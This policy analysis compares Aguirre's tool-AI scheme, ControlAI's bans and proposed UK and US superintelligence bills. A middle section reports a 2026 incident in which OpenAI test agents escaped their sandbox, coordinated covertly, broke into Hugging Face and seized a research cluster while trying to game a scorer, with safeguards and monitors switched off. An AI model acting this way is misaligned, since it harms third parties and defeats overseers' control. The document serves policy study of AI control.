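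A frontier model of 2026 that its developer sells only as a chat assistant is general, as GPT-4 already was, and intelligent by a standard that o3 met in early 2025. The definition of autonomy also covers what a system can easily be made to do, and turning this assistant into an agent takes a few dozen lines of code. METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours leave little doubt that the agent could perform many-step tasks. The assistant is therefore strong in all three properties and belongs in RT-3, along with the same model running in a scaffold with a database password. If autonomy depended only on how the product works, the assistant would be strong in two properties and belong in RT-2.

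| System | Tier by current use alone | Tier under Aguirre's definition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in a chat window | RT-1 | RT-1 |
| 2026 frontier model, chat only | RT-2 | RT-3 |
| The same model in an agent scaffold | RT-3 | RT-3 |

All three rows assume a model below the computing limits. Above them, how the developer sells it makes no difference.

The modification clause makes sense because an RT-3 developer needs approval before training, when there is no product yet and the authority can only judge what the model might become. Aguirre also advises regulators to assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model, and that even closed models will spread unless their security is very good. Without the clause, one company could sell a "chat" model and another could sell the loop to run it in. The drawback is that a developer that designs a frontier model for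 low autonomy gets no credit unless the design is hard to undo. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from capability.

### Could a frontier model count as passive?

The test for the passive safe harbour is stricter still. Unless a person is directly involved and in control, the system must have very little ability to act or to work through a complicated job, "even under modest modification". A system without strong autonomy can still fail this test, and the developer must prove that it passes. GPT-4 in a loop was a poor agent but had some ability to act, so it might have failed too, though its developer could have claimed that it was weak.

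A frontier developer has no such alternative, because its model is too capable and versatile to count as weak or narrow. The computing threshold is at most 10²⁶ training operations, the top of the range Aguirre gives for leading models in early 2025. Guaranteeing that the model is safe would be harder than proving that it is passive. General assistants will therefore probably have to qualify as passive to stay under ordinary liability as they improve.

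Whether current frontier models qualify for the exemption depends on what counts as "the AI". If it means the weights, none qualify, because adding a scaffold leaves the weights unchanged and is about as modest a modification as anyone could make. If it means the service that customers buy, the answer depends on how the developer sells it. A model with downloadable weights doesn't qualify, since anyone can build a scaffold around it, and neither does a model that customers' software can call directly, since that software can supply the loop. A service that offers only a chat window and keeps the weights on the developer's own machines is more likely to qualify. It fits Aguirre's informal description, in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, of systems that "sit there until you ask them to do something". But a customer could still write a program that types into the window and carries out the instructions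 it gets back.

To help prove that its assistant is passive, the developer could give an independent team a month and a budget to turn it into an agent, then report the longest task the agent completed. If the team failed, that would be some evidence of passivity, though somebody might write a better scaffold a year later. The team would probably succeed, because a model needs much of the same skill to repair billing code from a chat window as it does to work in a loop. Training the model to be bad at calling tools might do little to prevent this, because a customer could describe the tools in plain English and have a short program translate the answers into commands.

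Evidence about access is more promising. The developer could show that it guards the weights well, offers no connection for outside software, and blocks accounts that send messages faster than a person could read the replies. An auditor would then have to decide whether getting around these measures counts as "modest" modification. Special chips might strengthen the developer's case. *Keep the Future Human* describes hardware that uses cryptography to bind a chip to particular software, much as a phone installs only approved versions of its operating system. Aguirre wants to use such chips to measure and limit computation, but a developer could perhaps also use them to tie a model to an approved chat program, so that stolen weights would not run anywhere else. The chips would not stop a customer's script from acting on the model's answers.

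Under the proposal's plain wording, no current frontier model would qualify for the passive safe harbour, and a closed chat service would qualify only on a generous reading. Aguirre leaves the details to standards that groups of companies would develop with nonprofits and government agencies, so the firms that want the exemption would help decide what "modest" means.

If no general assistant can qualify for the exemption, the scheme loses part of its purpose. Aguirre wants liability to push companies toward safer designs, but a developer that faces strict liability either way gets no legal reward for selling a chat window instead of an agent. It would still pay less in damages if the chat window caused less harm, but that saving might be small next to what customers will pay for agents.

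### What tool AI would keep

Aguirre wants to keep what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that stays under human control. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says that by stopping short of superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that people have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and that some of the most capable, such as those for scientific prediction, are narrow and well within his computing limits. Medical researchers need better tools more than they need replacements. He admits that some cures would come later and that this would be a real loss. But he thinks almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits after a delay, while a disaster might be irreversible. People who are dying now could not wait, so his argument holds only if the risk of disaster is large enough to outweigh their loss.

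This argument supports giving up AGI and superintelligence more strongly than it supports giving up unattended work by existing models. The loss of unattended work would be immediate, since the engineer would have to stay at her desk while the billing agent ran. Aguirre does not propose giving up all such work. His examples of tool AI include "competent but narrow and controllable agents", and an agent that can edit only invoice code sounds like one. But the narrow safe harbour requires a system designed and *trained* for a limited set of tasks, which excludes a general model in a narrow scaffold. The billing agent's developer would need to guarantee control of the agent instead.

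For any system with some autonomy, Aguirre wants guarantees that limit its scope of action. Each guarantee should include the probability of some event and a reason to believe that figure. For the billing agent, the event might be a refund of more than $500 without approval. The scaffold is ordinary software, so a programmer might be able to prove mathematically that it never carries out such a command. Aguirre favours this method, known as formal verification, and suggests using it, for example, to prove that a person can shut a program down. In early 2025 he thought it practical only for quite short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to extend it to scaffolds and even to models.

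Such a proof would limit the agent's authority over the company's money, but it would not show that four hundred refunds of $40 are owed. The developer would need tests for that. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To claim less than one failure in 10,000 runs, the developer would therefore need about 30,000 failure-free runs in realistic conditions, and probably a new set whenever the model changed.

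### *Control Inversion*

Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), is more pessimistic about control and advocates no particular policies. It defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It argues that people could not have such control over a superintelligence, though formally verified systems, built with extreme care and expanded gradually, might in theory make it possible.

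His policy views seem to have changed little. The *Keep the Future Human* website still lists the same four measures: tracking computing power, capping it, stricter liability and tiered safety standards. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 interview, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he again argued for tools under human control, with liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the AI.

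*Control Inversion* makes an argument that also applies to passive systems. It imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her company, so that her eight hours of sleep last 400 hours for the staff, or more than two weeks. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 435*, writes that the well-meaning staff would find ways around her and move decisions to where they could be made in time. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive". An engineer who must approve every step of an agent's work is in a similar but milder position, since METR estimates that agents work at several times human speed rather than fifty. As models get faster, though, her approvals will take up a growing share of the time each job needs, and her company will have more reason to remove them. A regulator that certified a system as passive on the day of sale would have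 to check later whether anyone was still approving its steps.

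## Bans on unbounded AI and on systems able to act beyond their environment

Aguirre's exemption for passive systems depends on a person staying in control of what the system does. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the nonprofit ControlAI, focuses more on how far a system's actions can reach, whether or not anyone is watching. Phase 0, which includes the plan's limits on existing models, would stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would create international institutions to keep that ban from collapsing under rivalry between countries, and Phase 2 would develop powerful AI that people can control.

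ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House's science office, briefly describes the four things the group wants to prohibit: superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, AI that breaks out of its environment, and unbounded AI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder explains that the ban on breaking out protects all the other limits, because a system that can leave its environment can get around any limits its developer has set there. Miotti compares an environment the system can leave to a jail cell that the prisoner can open.

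He admits that the name "unbounded AI" is a little arcane. The idea comes from engineering, where the designer of a bridge can calculate how many cars it will hold before anyone builds it. AI developers instead train a model first and then find out what it can do, sometimes a year after testing it. An AI is bounded if its developer can say before deployment what it will and won't be able to do under given conditions. A system is therefore unbounded if it is unpredictable in ways that matter, even if it isn't very powerful. The submission would forbid developing or deploying a system without "a robust safety case" about its "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons.

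### What would stay legal

Miotti's clearest examples of bounded systems are narrow. A network that looks for cancer is trained only on medical images and can output only text, so its developer can be confident that it won't hack anything. AlphaFold is much more powerful, but it outputs only protein structures. Miotti thinks developers could bound general systems too, though he says nobody has. A developer might show, for instance, that a model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model has not inferred any from other text. That would be hard to show for a model trained on a large part of the internet, and it would rule out only one capability.

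Read literally, the ban on unbounded AI would therefore cover every general-purpose assistant now on sale until its developer produced such a case. ControlAI doesn't seem to want that. Miotti says he is happy with the answers he gets from ChatGPT, and that a world with only chatbots would have smaller problems. He worries instead about general agents with tools and an internet connection.

The 2025 submission also includes a licensing system, which would make little sense if no frontier model could be legal. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the upper end of Aguirre's range for leading models in early 2025. Data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a separate licence. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence and would have to declare the application's purpose and sector.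 The four prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence.

The application licence handles the billing engineer's case better than Aguirre's safe harbour does. Her chat window and her agent use the same weights but are different applications, so a regulator could license one and refuse the other. Approval would be automatic for an application substantially like one already licensed, provided it brought no significant upgrade in capability. Thousands of companies could therefore run billing agents once the regulator had licensed the first. Much would depend on whether adding a scaffold to a licensed chat model counts as a significant upgrade, which the submission leaves open.

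### Three rules in one phrase

ControlAI's ban on breaking out would prohibit AI systems from escaping their designated environments. It would also prohibit them from accessing outside systems or networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the degree or scope of access unsafe by design. One purpose the submission gives is to keep models from becoming "capable of evading security measures". The ban therefore restricts both what a system can do and what its owner lets it do, and the ban on unbounded AI adds a rule about what its developer can prove. These three rules give different results when applied to real products.

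A capability ban would forbid any system able to leave its environment. An authority rule would forbid anyone from letting a system act outside its environment. A proof rule would forbid running a system unless its developer could show in advance how far its actions might reach.

| System | Capability ban | Authority rule | Proof rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-browsing assistant | Legal only if the model is bad at breaking into computers | Legal if the regulator accepts reading web pages | Legal if the developer can show that reading pages is all it can do |
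| Coding agent with internet access | Probably illegal if the agent is any good | Legal only for approved sites and accounts | Illegal unless something outside the model reliably limits it |
| Offline model skilled at finding software flaws | Illegal if "able" means able once connected | Legal | Depends on whether the developer must prove where it can act or what it can do |

The web-browsing assistant looks up pages and summarises them for a user. This requires contact with an outside network, so an authority rule with no exceptions would ban ordinary search. ControlAI avoids the problem by letting the regulator decide how much access is too much. The proof rule is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a page may contain text that the model treats as an instruction. The developer would do better to show that the scaffold's only tool fetches pages than to predict how the model will respond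 to every page.

How much an authority rule restricts the coding agent depends on who defines the agent's environment. If the billing engineer can designate the customer database, the live system and the whole internet as her agent's environment, the agent can do almost anything without leaving it. The rule therefore needs a regulator, or at least someone other than the user, to set an outer limit. The capability ban has a different problem. To repair code, an agent has to notice where a program does something its programmers didn't intend, and much of the work of finding security flaws is the same.

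The offline model runs on a computer with no network connection and examines code that people bring to it. It has no authority outside that computer and couldn't use any. A capability ban could still make it illegal because somebody might later connect it to a network, which is the reasoning behind Aguirre's modification clause. The ban would also take the model away from people who use it to find flaws before attackers do. Under the proof rule, its developer could easily show that it can't reach anything outside the computer, but could never show that it lacks a capability of concern. ControlAI's wording is about capabilities of concern, so the model would probably fail.

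### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running models skilled at finding software flaws in an environment that was supposed to be closed. According to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, published in August, each agent worked in its own sandbox with a command line, Python and, for some tasks, a browser. It could install software packages from a store that OpenAI hosted internally. Some tasks allowed limited access to web content and others allowed none. Agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag.

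The agents found ways to leave messages for one another. On 8 July, some of them reached the public internet, where they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained some internal data and credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and used an account on another company's service to store files. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

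Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and the research group Redwood Research. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the unapproved message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were running an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

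The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the main motive was somewhat different: agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

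### How long it took to notice

The events of July had a long prelude, and OpenAI saw parts of it.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of the later incident response did not learn how significant it was |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during a test | A security tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue |
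| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package store, which they already controlled | Took the store offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Continued working against OpenAI's own network | Read Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in and asked whether OpenAI's data was affected |
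| 19–20 July | Took over a research cluster | Investigated a new alert and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

Detection came 11 days after the agents reached the internet on 8 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face, and nearly eight weeks after the first signs in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by 27 June, responders had traced the activity to agents using a message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own files.

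OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests were off, as was auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user. The agents also ran without the system prompts, or standing instructions, that tell OpenAI's commercial agents to stay within bounds. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests.

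OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. When it ran similar tests with the instructions and scaffold from its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

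These claims are plausible, since the agents were remarkably open in their reasoning about what they were doing, but they are less reassuring than they sound. The technical report calls the experiments preliminary. The claim about the monitor is about the version used in August, after OpenAI had studied what to look for. The classifiers would have flagged the exercise itself as dangerous, which is different from detecting that an agent has left its sandbox. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have remained. Those seven might never have found each other, though it took only one agent to start the main message board.

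OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but the METR and Redwood Research investigation did not test the claims about guardrails because the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope (Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the missed warnings in May and June and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted anything important that it removed.

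Somebody also has to act when a guardrail raises an alarm, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test. OpenAI has since changed its procedure and now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Would any of the rules have prevented it?

OpenAI was in effect already following an authority rule, because it had not permitted these agents to use the internet or contact Hugging Face. Before 8 July, an inspector who checked only permissions would have found little to object to. The agents acted without permission. A law could still punish the company afterwards, which would give it a reason to build better sandboxes, but the rule alone does not contain a system that can escape its sandbox.

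The reasoning of some agents shows that they had recognised the limit. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. Another held back because its task did not cover outside systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took that as authorisation. A few refused to take part. An authority rule would have to specify that only a person can extend an agent's permissions, and developers would have to train models to disregard permission from any other source.

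A capability ban would have prevented the incident by forbidding anyone to build the models. But it would also have removed GPT-5.6 Sol from sale, since agents running that model reproduced part of the attack. It might have removed much earlier models too. Miotti's example of a system breaking out is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. When o1 was given a broken security exercise, it got past one layer of its test environment to finish the task, although it never left the server. If that counts as breaking out, a capability ban would have stopped development at about the level of o1, and most of today's assistants would not exist.

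Miotti does not go this far. He would require the company to show that its model can't break out. If the company finds that the model can, it must remove or constrain that ability, and if it can do neither, the system should not exist. Allowing the company to constrain the ability makes the rule much more practical, but the rule then depends on a judgement about whether the sandbox will contain the model, rather than on a limit on the model itself. Miotti wants outside inspectors to make that judgement, partly because people disagree about what counts as breaking out.

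The proof rule might have made a difference, though not at the start. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got out by using flaws nobody knew of. A regulator reading OpenAI's safety case in April might well have accepted it. By 5 July, however, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a service inside the environment, so the case would no longer have been valid. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew of and restarted the tests two days later. A regulator with the power to demand a new case would have had good reason to ask why the agents kept looking for ways out and whether they would find another.

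Such a case would also have to allow for the number of agents. If each run has a probability *q* of escaping and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* runs escapes is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If *q* is one in 10,000, a single run looks safe, but the chance of at least one escape in 20,000 runs is about 86%. That figure assumes the runs are independent, and the runs in July were not, because an agent that found a way out could tell the others. A safety case for one agent is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a test that launches tens of thousands.

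The barrier can also fail when the agent is unaware of it. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* describes how an Anthropic model working in a fictional test setting published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

### Is bounded AI workable?

*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for trying to keep capable systems within bounds, though the incident might suggest that nobody can. It starts from the researcher Adam Shimi's description of the alignment problem, in which the danger comes from systems whose effect on the world is of unknown size and cannot be interrupted. If that is the problem, people could avoid it by building systems whose effects are reliably limited and interruptible, even if the systems are scheming to escape those limits.

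The essay proposes to do this by treating capability as many separate quantities. If *cᵢ* is a system's level at skill *i*, a bounded system would satisfy

cᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every skill that people want from it, and cⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every skill that would make it dangerous

where *uᵢ* is the level at which a skill becomes useful and *dⱼ* the level at which one becomes dangerous. AlphaFold meets both conditions comfortably. If enough systems like it could deliver most of what people want from AI, giving up the unbounded kind would cost much less.

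The conditions conflict when a useful skill and a dangerous one are largely the same, as with repairing code and finding flaws in it. Persistence is also both useful and dangerous. OpenAI trains models to keep working because hard tasks require it, but its technical report found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. A developer can't easily make an agent persist with the billing fault but stop at the sandbox wall, so most of the limits on general agents have to come from the environment.

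The main practical objection is that a useful system needs channels to the world. A model on a sealed computer is fully bounded, but it is useless if nobody reads its output. The billing agent needs the company's code, some customer records to test against, and a way to deliver the repair. OpenAI's test agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them a way to get some. OpenAI concluded in its report that denying agents direct internet access is not enough if they can reach a shared service that is connected to the internet. Commercial pressure will tend to add more channels. In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host, Gus Docker, expects people to connect AI to their email and calendars, and Miotti agrees that wider access looks profitable in the short term.

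But even a narrow channel may preserve much of the value. The engineer could run her agent in an offline sandbox and let it pass out a single file of proposed changes for her to read. She would give up the automatic release and the refunds. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a billing repair, but an agent that books travel or monitors live prices would lose most of its purpose. The sandbox also has to contain the particular model inside it, so one that was adequate for last year's model needs testing again with this year's.

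A reader commenting on *Bounded AI might be viable* doubts that people would refrain from building more powerful AI just because bounded systems were already very useful to them. Competition makes restraint harder, since a company that keeps its agents offline can lose customers to one that doesn't. Miotti would address this by making the limits compulsory in every country, with an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor large stocks of computing power.

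## How bills in Britain and the United States define independent action

ControlAI treats national laws as a first step toward the worldwide limits that Miotti wants, and it has drafted one for Britain. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping on the text. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, and Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September. Both bills would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Models already in use are affected more by the bills' rules on precursors, which are capabilities, resources or lines of research that lead toward superintelligence.

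A legislature can restrict what a system is able to do, or it can restrict what people let the system do. The two bills mostly restrict what systems are able to do, and such limits apply even to a system that nobody uses. Their sponsors nevertheless talk about machines that act on their own. Sanders asked in an interview whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

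### The four skills in the British bill

The British bill's central ban covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can disable, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Autonomy is not part of this definition, but it was part of the definition of superintelligence in an earlier amendment by Sobel, which would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that definition includes the ability to "autonomously compromise national security".

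In ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, clause 5, on precursor skills, uses a similar word, "independently". The version that Sobel introduced may differ from the draft in places, but its central definition, as quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches the draft except for "capability" in place of "capabilities".

Clause 5 would require the Home Secretary to list four skills in regulations, and would allow more later with Parliament's approval.

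| Precursor skill | What the system can do independently |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | Get into computer systems or networks without authorisation |
| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into acts that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm |
| Financial resource acquisition | Obtain or control enough money, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, services or staff |
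| High-risk technology development | Design, make, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk to public safety or national security |

The technology skill covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm. A system that designs delivery vans by itself might count if a court considered the vans dangerous enough.

The manipulation skill needs no tools, since a system can persuade someone through chat alone. The harm can be physical, material or psychological, and the draft mentions psychosis and lasting social isolation. Persuading people to express an opinion doesn't count if human rights law protects the expression. The skill also has to be fairly general, which seems to exclude a system that can persuade people to do only one kind of thing.

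### When a skill counts as independent

Under clause 5(4), a system has a skill independently if it is capable of exercising the skill while any person's involvement is

- "nominal or perfunctory",
- "limited to providing resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system", or
- too slight in some other way to give people meaningful direction or control over the material steps.

The test concerns what the system could do with that little help, not how people actually use it. This has some surprising results.

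For example, a man who knows nothing about computer security might use a chat assistant to get into his former employer's network. The assistant tells him what to type, and he types it and pastes back whatever appears on the screen. After an hour he is in. The assistant has no tools and has not connected to the network, so it has almost no autonomy by the definition used so far. Under clause 5(4), however, it has the skill independently, because the man supplied only access and execution.

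A defence lawyer could argue that the defendant chose the target, which is more than execution. That probably wouldn't help, because choosing the target gave him no control over the steps the assistant took to break in. A security expert who picked the techniques and corrected the assistant's mistakes would have that control. But one expert's success wouldn't show that the assistant needs an expert, and if a novice can also use it to break in, the skill is independent.

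This closes a gap in rules that cover only agents, because a developer couldn't avoid the clause by selling only a chat window and letting customers or hired workers carry out the model's instructions. It also means that clause 5 has no equivalent of Aguirre's exemption for passive systems, since a model that only outputs text can have all four skills.

An assistant with tools might look for weaknesses in a network while an experienced engineer reads each command before the scaffold runs it and rejects about one in ten. This is close supervision by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't affect the result if the assistant could have broken in without the engineer.

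The words "nominal or perfunctory" weaken any argument by the developer that the system as sold can't do anything without a person because the approval step is part of it. If someone can approve 500 commands unread, the system can exercise its skill with perfunctory human involvement, however careful this engineer is. A person's role counts against independence only if the system would fail without it. Agents would therefore count as more independent under the clause as models improve, even if every agent kept the same supervisor. The same is true of Feng and colleagues' test for certifying agents.

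Adding a scaffold to an existing model is harder to classify. The draft defines an AI system by its ability to adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A model and its scaffold therefore make a system together, and whoever joins them has arguably developed one. Whether doing so is a crime depends mostly on whether a precursor skill has undergone a "material improvement".

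Suppose a tester sets up 100 practice networks. With a novice typing the instructions it gives, the model gets into 30 of them. In a scaffold with no human help, it gets into 34. Clause 5(4) credits the chat model with the 30, so the scaffold adds only four. If the clause counted only what a system does with its own tools, the chat model would score zero and the scaffold would add all 34. Counting the novice's actions as the model's therefore makes the scaffold look less important. That may be realistic for a single break-in but not for a thousand at once, since the chat model would need a thousand novices.

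The draft also leaves the baseline for an improvement unclear. Clause 13, which lets the Home Secretary prescribe precautions, calls an improvement material if an expert would see "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity". That suggests comparing a system with its own earlier state, which is awkward for a model that a company trains from scratch. A start-up's first model might count as an improvement because it has no earlier version, even if it is far worse at hacking than anything on the market. The definition also applies only to clause 13, and the clauses that create the most serious offences use the same phrase without defining it.

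### Who would be committing a crime

Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally do anything designed to develop superintelligence or help develop it. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping. A London security firm that builds a better scaffold for testing its clients' defences would seem to commit this offence, even though every client has agreed to the test, because the scaffold would also be better at breaking into networks without their owners' consent. It is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was a by-product of other research. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

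The billing engineer is in a better position because she built her scaffold to stop double charges, so prosecutors would have to rely on recklessness. The draft presumes a substantial risk if her work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, but prosecutors would also have to show that a reasonable person with her knowledge and resources would have considered the risk more carefully or stopped. As an individual, she also has a defence if she can show that she did not intend to take part in anything that might break the Act, that she could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and that she took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

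One provision further reduces the legal value of supervision. A court deciding whether someone was reckless must consider any extra precautions they took, except those designed to manage the risks from superintelligence instead of preventing its development. A sandbox or an approval step would probably count as managing the risk, so the court might disregard the fact that a developer sold its model only in a tightly supervised product.

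For a company, the fine can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £5 billion could face a fine of £500 million. If the offence continued, the court could add up to about £685,000 a day, which is 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The court would also have to order the company to forfeit the model's weights, the training data and every copy, and would normally order them destroyed.

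### What the British bill leaves alone

The rest of the draft contains no exemption for existing models, academic research or defensive security. It also binds the Crown, so the armed forces would have to comply. The draft forbids operating a system only if it is superintelligent, which reduces the effect of having no exemption. A company could go on using an assistant with a precursor skill such as hacking, or run it unsupervised as an agent for days, as long as nobody materially improved the skill.

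For existing models, the bill mostly restricts development and leaves autonomous use unrestricted. It would try to hold four skills at roughly their current level. The precautions in clause 13 serve this purpose and would have to include filtering training data, avoiding training that rewards the skills, and looking for other abilities that might improve them indirectly. The last requirement would be hard to meet for coding agents, because repairing code overlaps so much with finding flaws in it.

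An offence under the bill requires a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps to take place in Britain. A London office that designed a model and directed its training on computers in Iowa would probably be covered. An American company that did everything in California would not be. Its British customers could still use the model, and might therefore have a more capable agent than any British developer could lawfully make.

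Clause 29 comes closest to a limit on use. The Home Secretary can order a person to stop or restrict the use of their system for up to six months if a precursor skill in it reaches or approaches a level that is a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary can renew the order, and can issue one even if nobody has broken a rule. The Home Secretary must consider whether something less restrictive would be enough, so an order might require a company to switch off its agents but let it keep running its chat assistant. Anyone who disobeys an order could face up to two years in prison.

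The Home Secretary could send inspectors to test the system and decide from the results whether a skill had reached that level. The developer could not watch or record the tests, which should make it harder to prepare a model for them. The draft also requires a scheme that lets people report accidental improvements without fear of prosecution, provided they took the prescribed measures. Without such a scheme, a law would discourage developers from finding out what their models can do.

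The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short case for new legislation, and Stan reports that its second reading was set for 13 November. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter supporting it. They also want the government to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill is not the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. That is a reasonable aim, but it means nobody has had to settle the draft's ambiguities. For example, one clause sets a fine for an offence under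 clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill, S. 5493, defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could devise a way to wipe out humanity or strip it of power, and then do it. Neither definition requires the system to act without supervision, so the bill would ban a machine that only answered questions if it answered them better than people in most fields.

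When the sponsors announced the bill at the start of September, their summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave a different definition. It would have covered any system that performs at or above the human level on a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. Matching people is much easier than outperforming them, and a broad range of tasks may be fewer than most tasks. The later wording is less likely to cover current models, though a court would still need some way to count domains.

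The words "easily be modified" cover systems that people can easily make more *capable*, whereas Aguirre's modification clause covers systems that people can easily make autonomous. Some modifications would do both. A scaffold lets a model write notes, check its work and try again, so the same weights might fall short of human performance in a chat window and exceed it in a scaffold. If the law includes the modification wording, the developer has to judge the chat model by what it could do in a good scaffold.

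The precursor rule is broader than either definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The ban includes deployment inside a company. The first characteristic is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A system's ability to change its own functions is probably on the list as well, since Stan reports that the bill's official summary treats it as a warning sign.

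Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. It cites a press release in which the bill's sponsors stated that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. If both statements are true, current models have two of the prohibited characteristics.

Politicians have reasons to make a danger sound immediate, and their press release is not a legal finding. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence on hacking, because some of the agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol. If "hack into computers" means what it appears to mean, OpenAI could not lawfully possess or sell that model. The claim about automating research is more disputable, because a model can automate part of a research project without being able to run a whole one.

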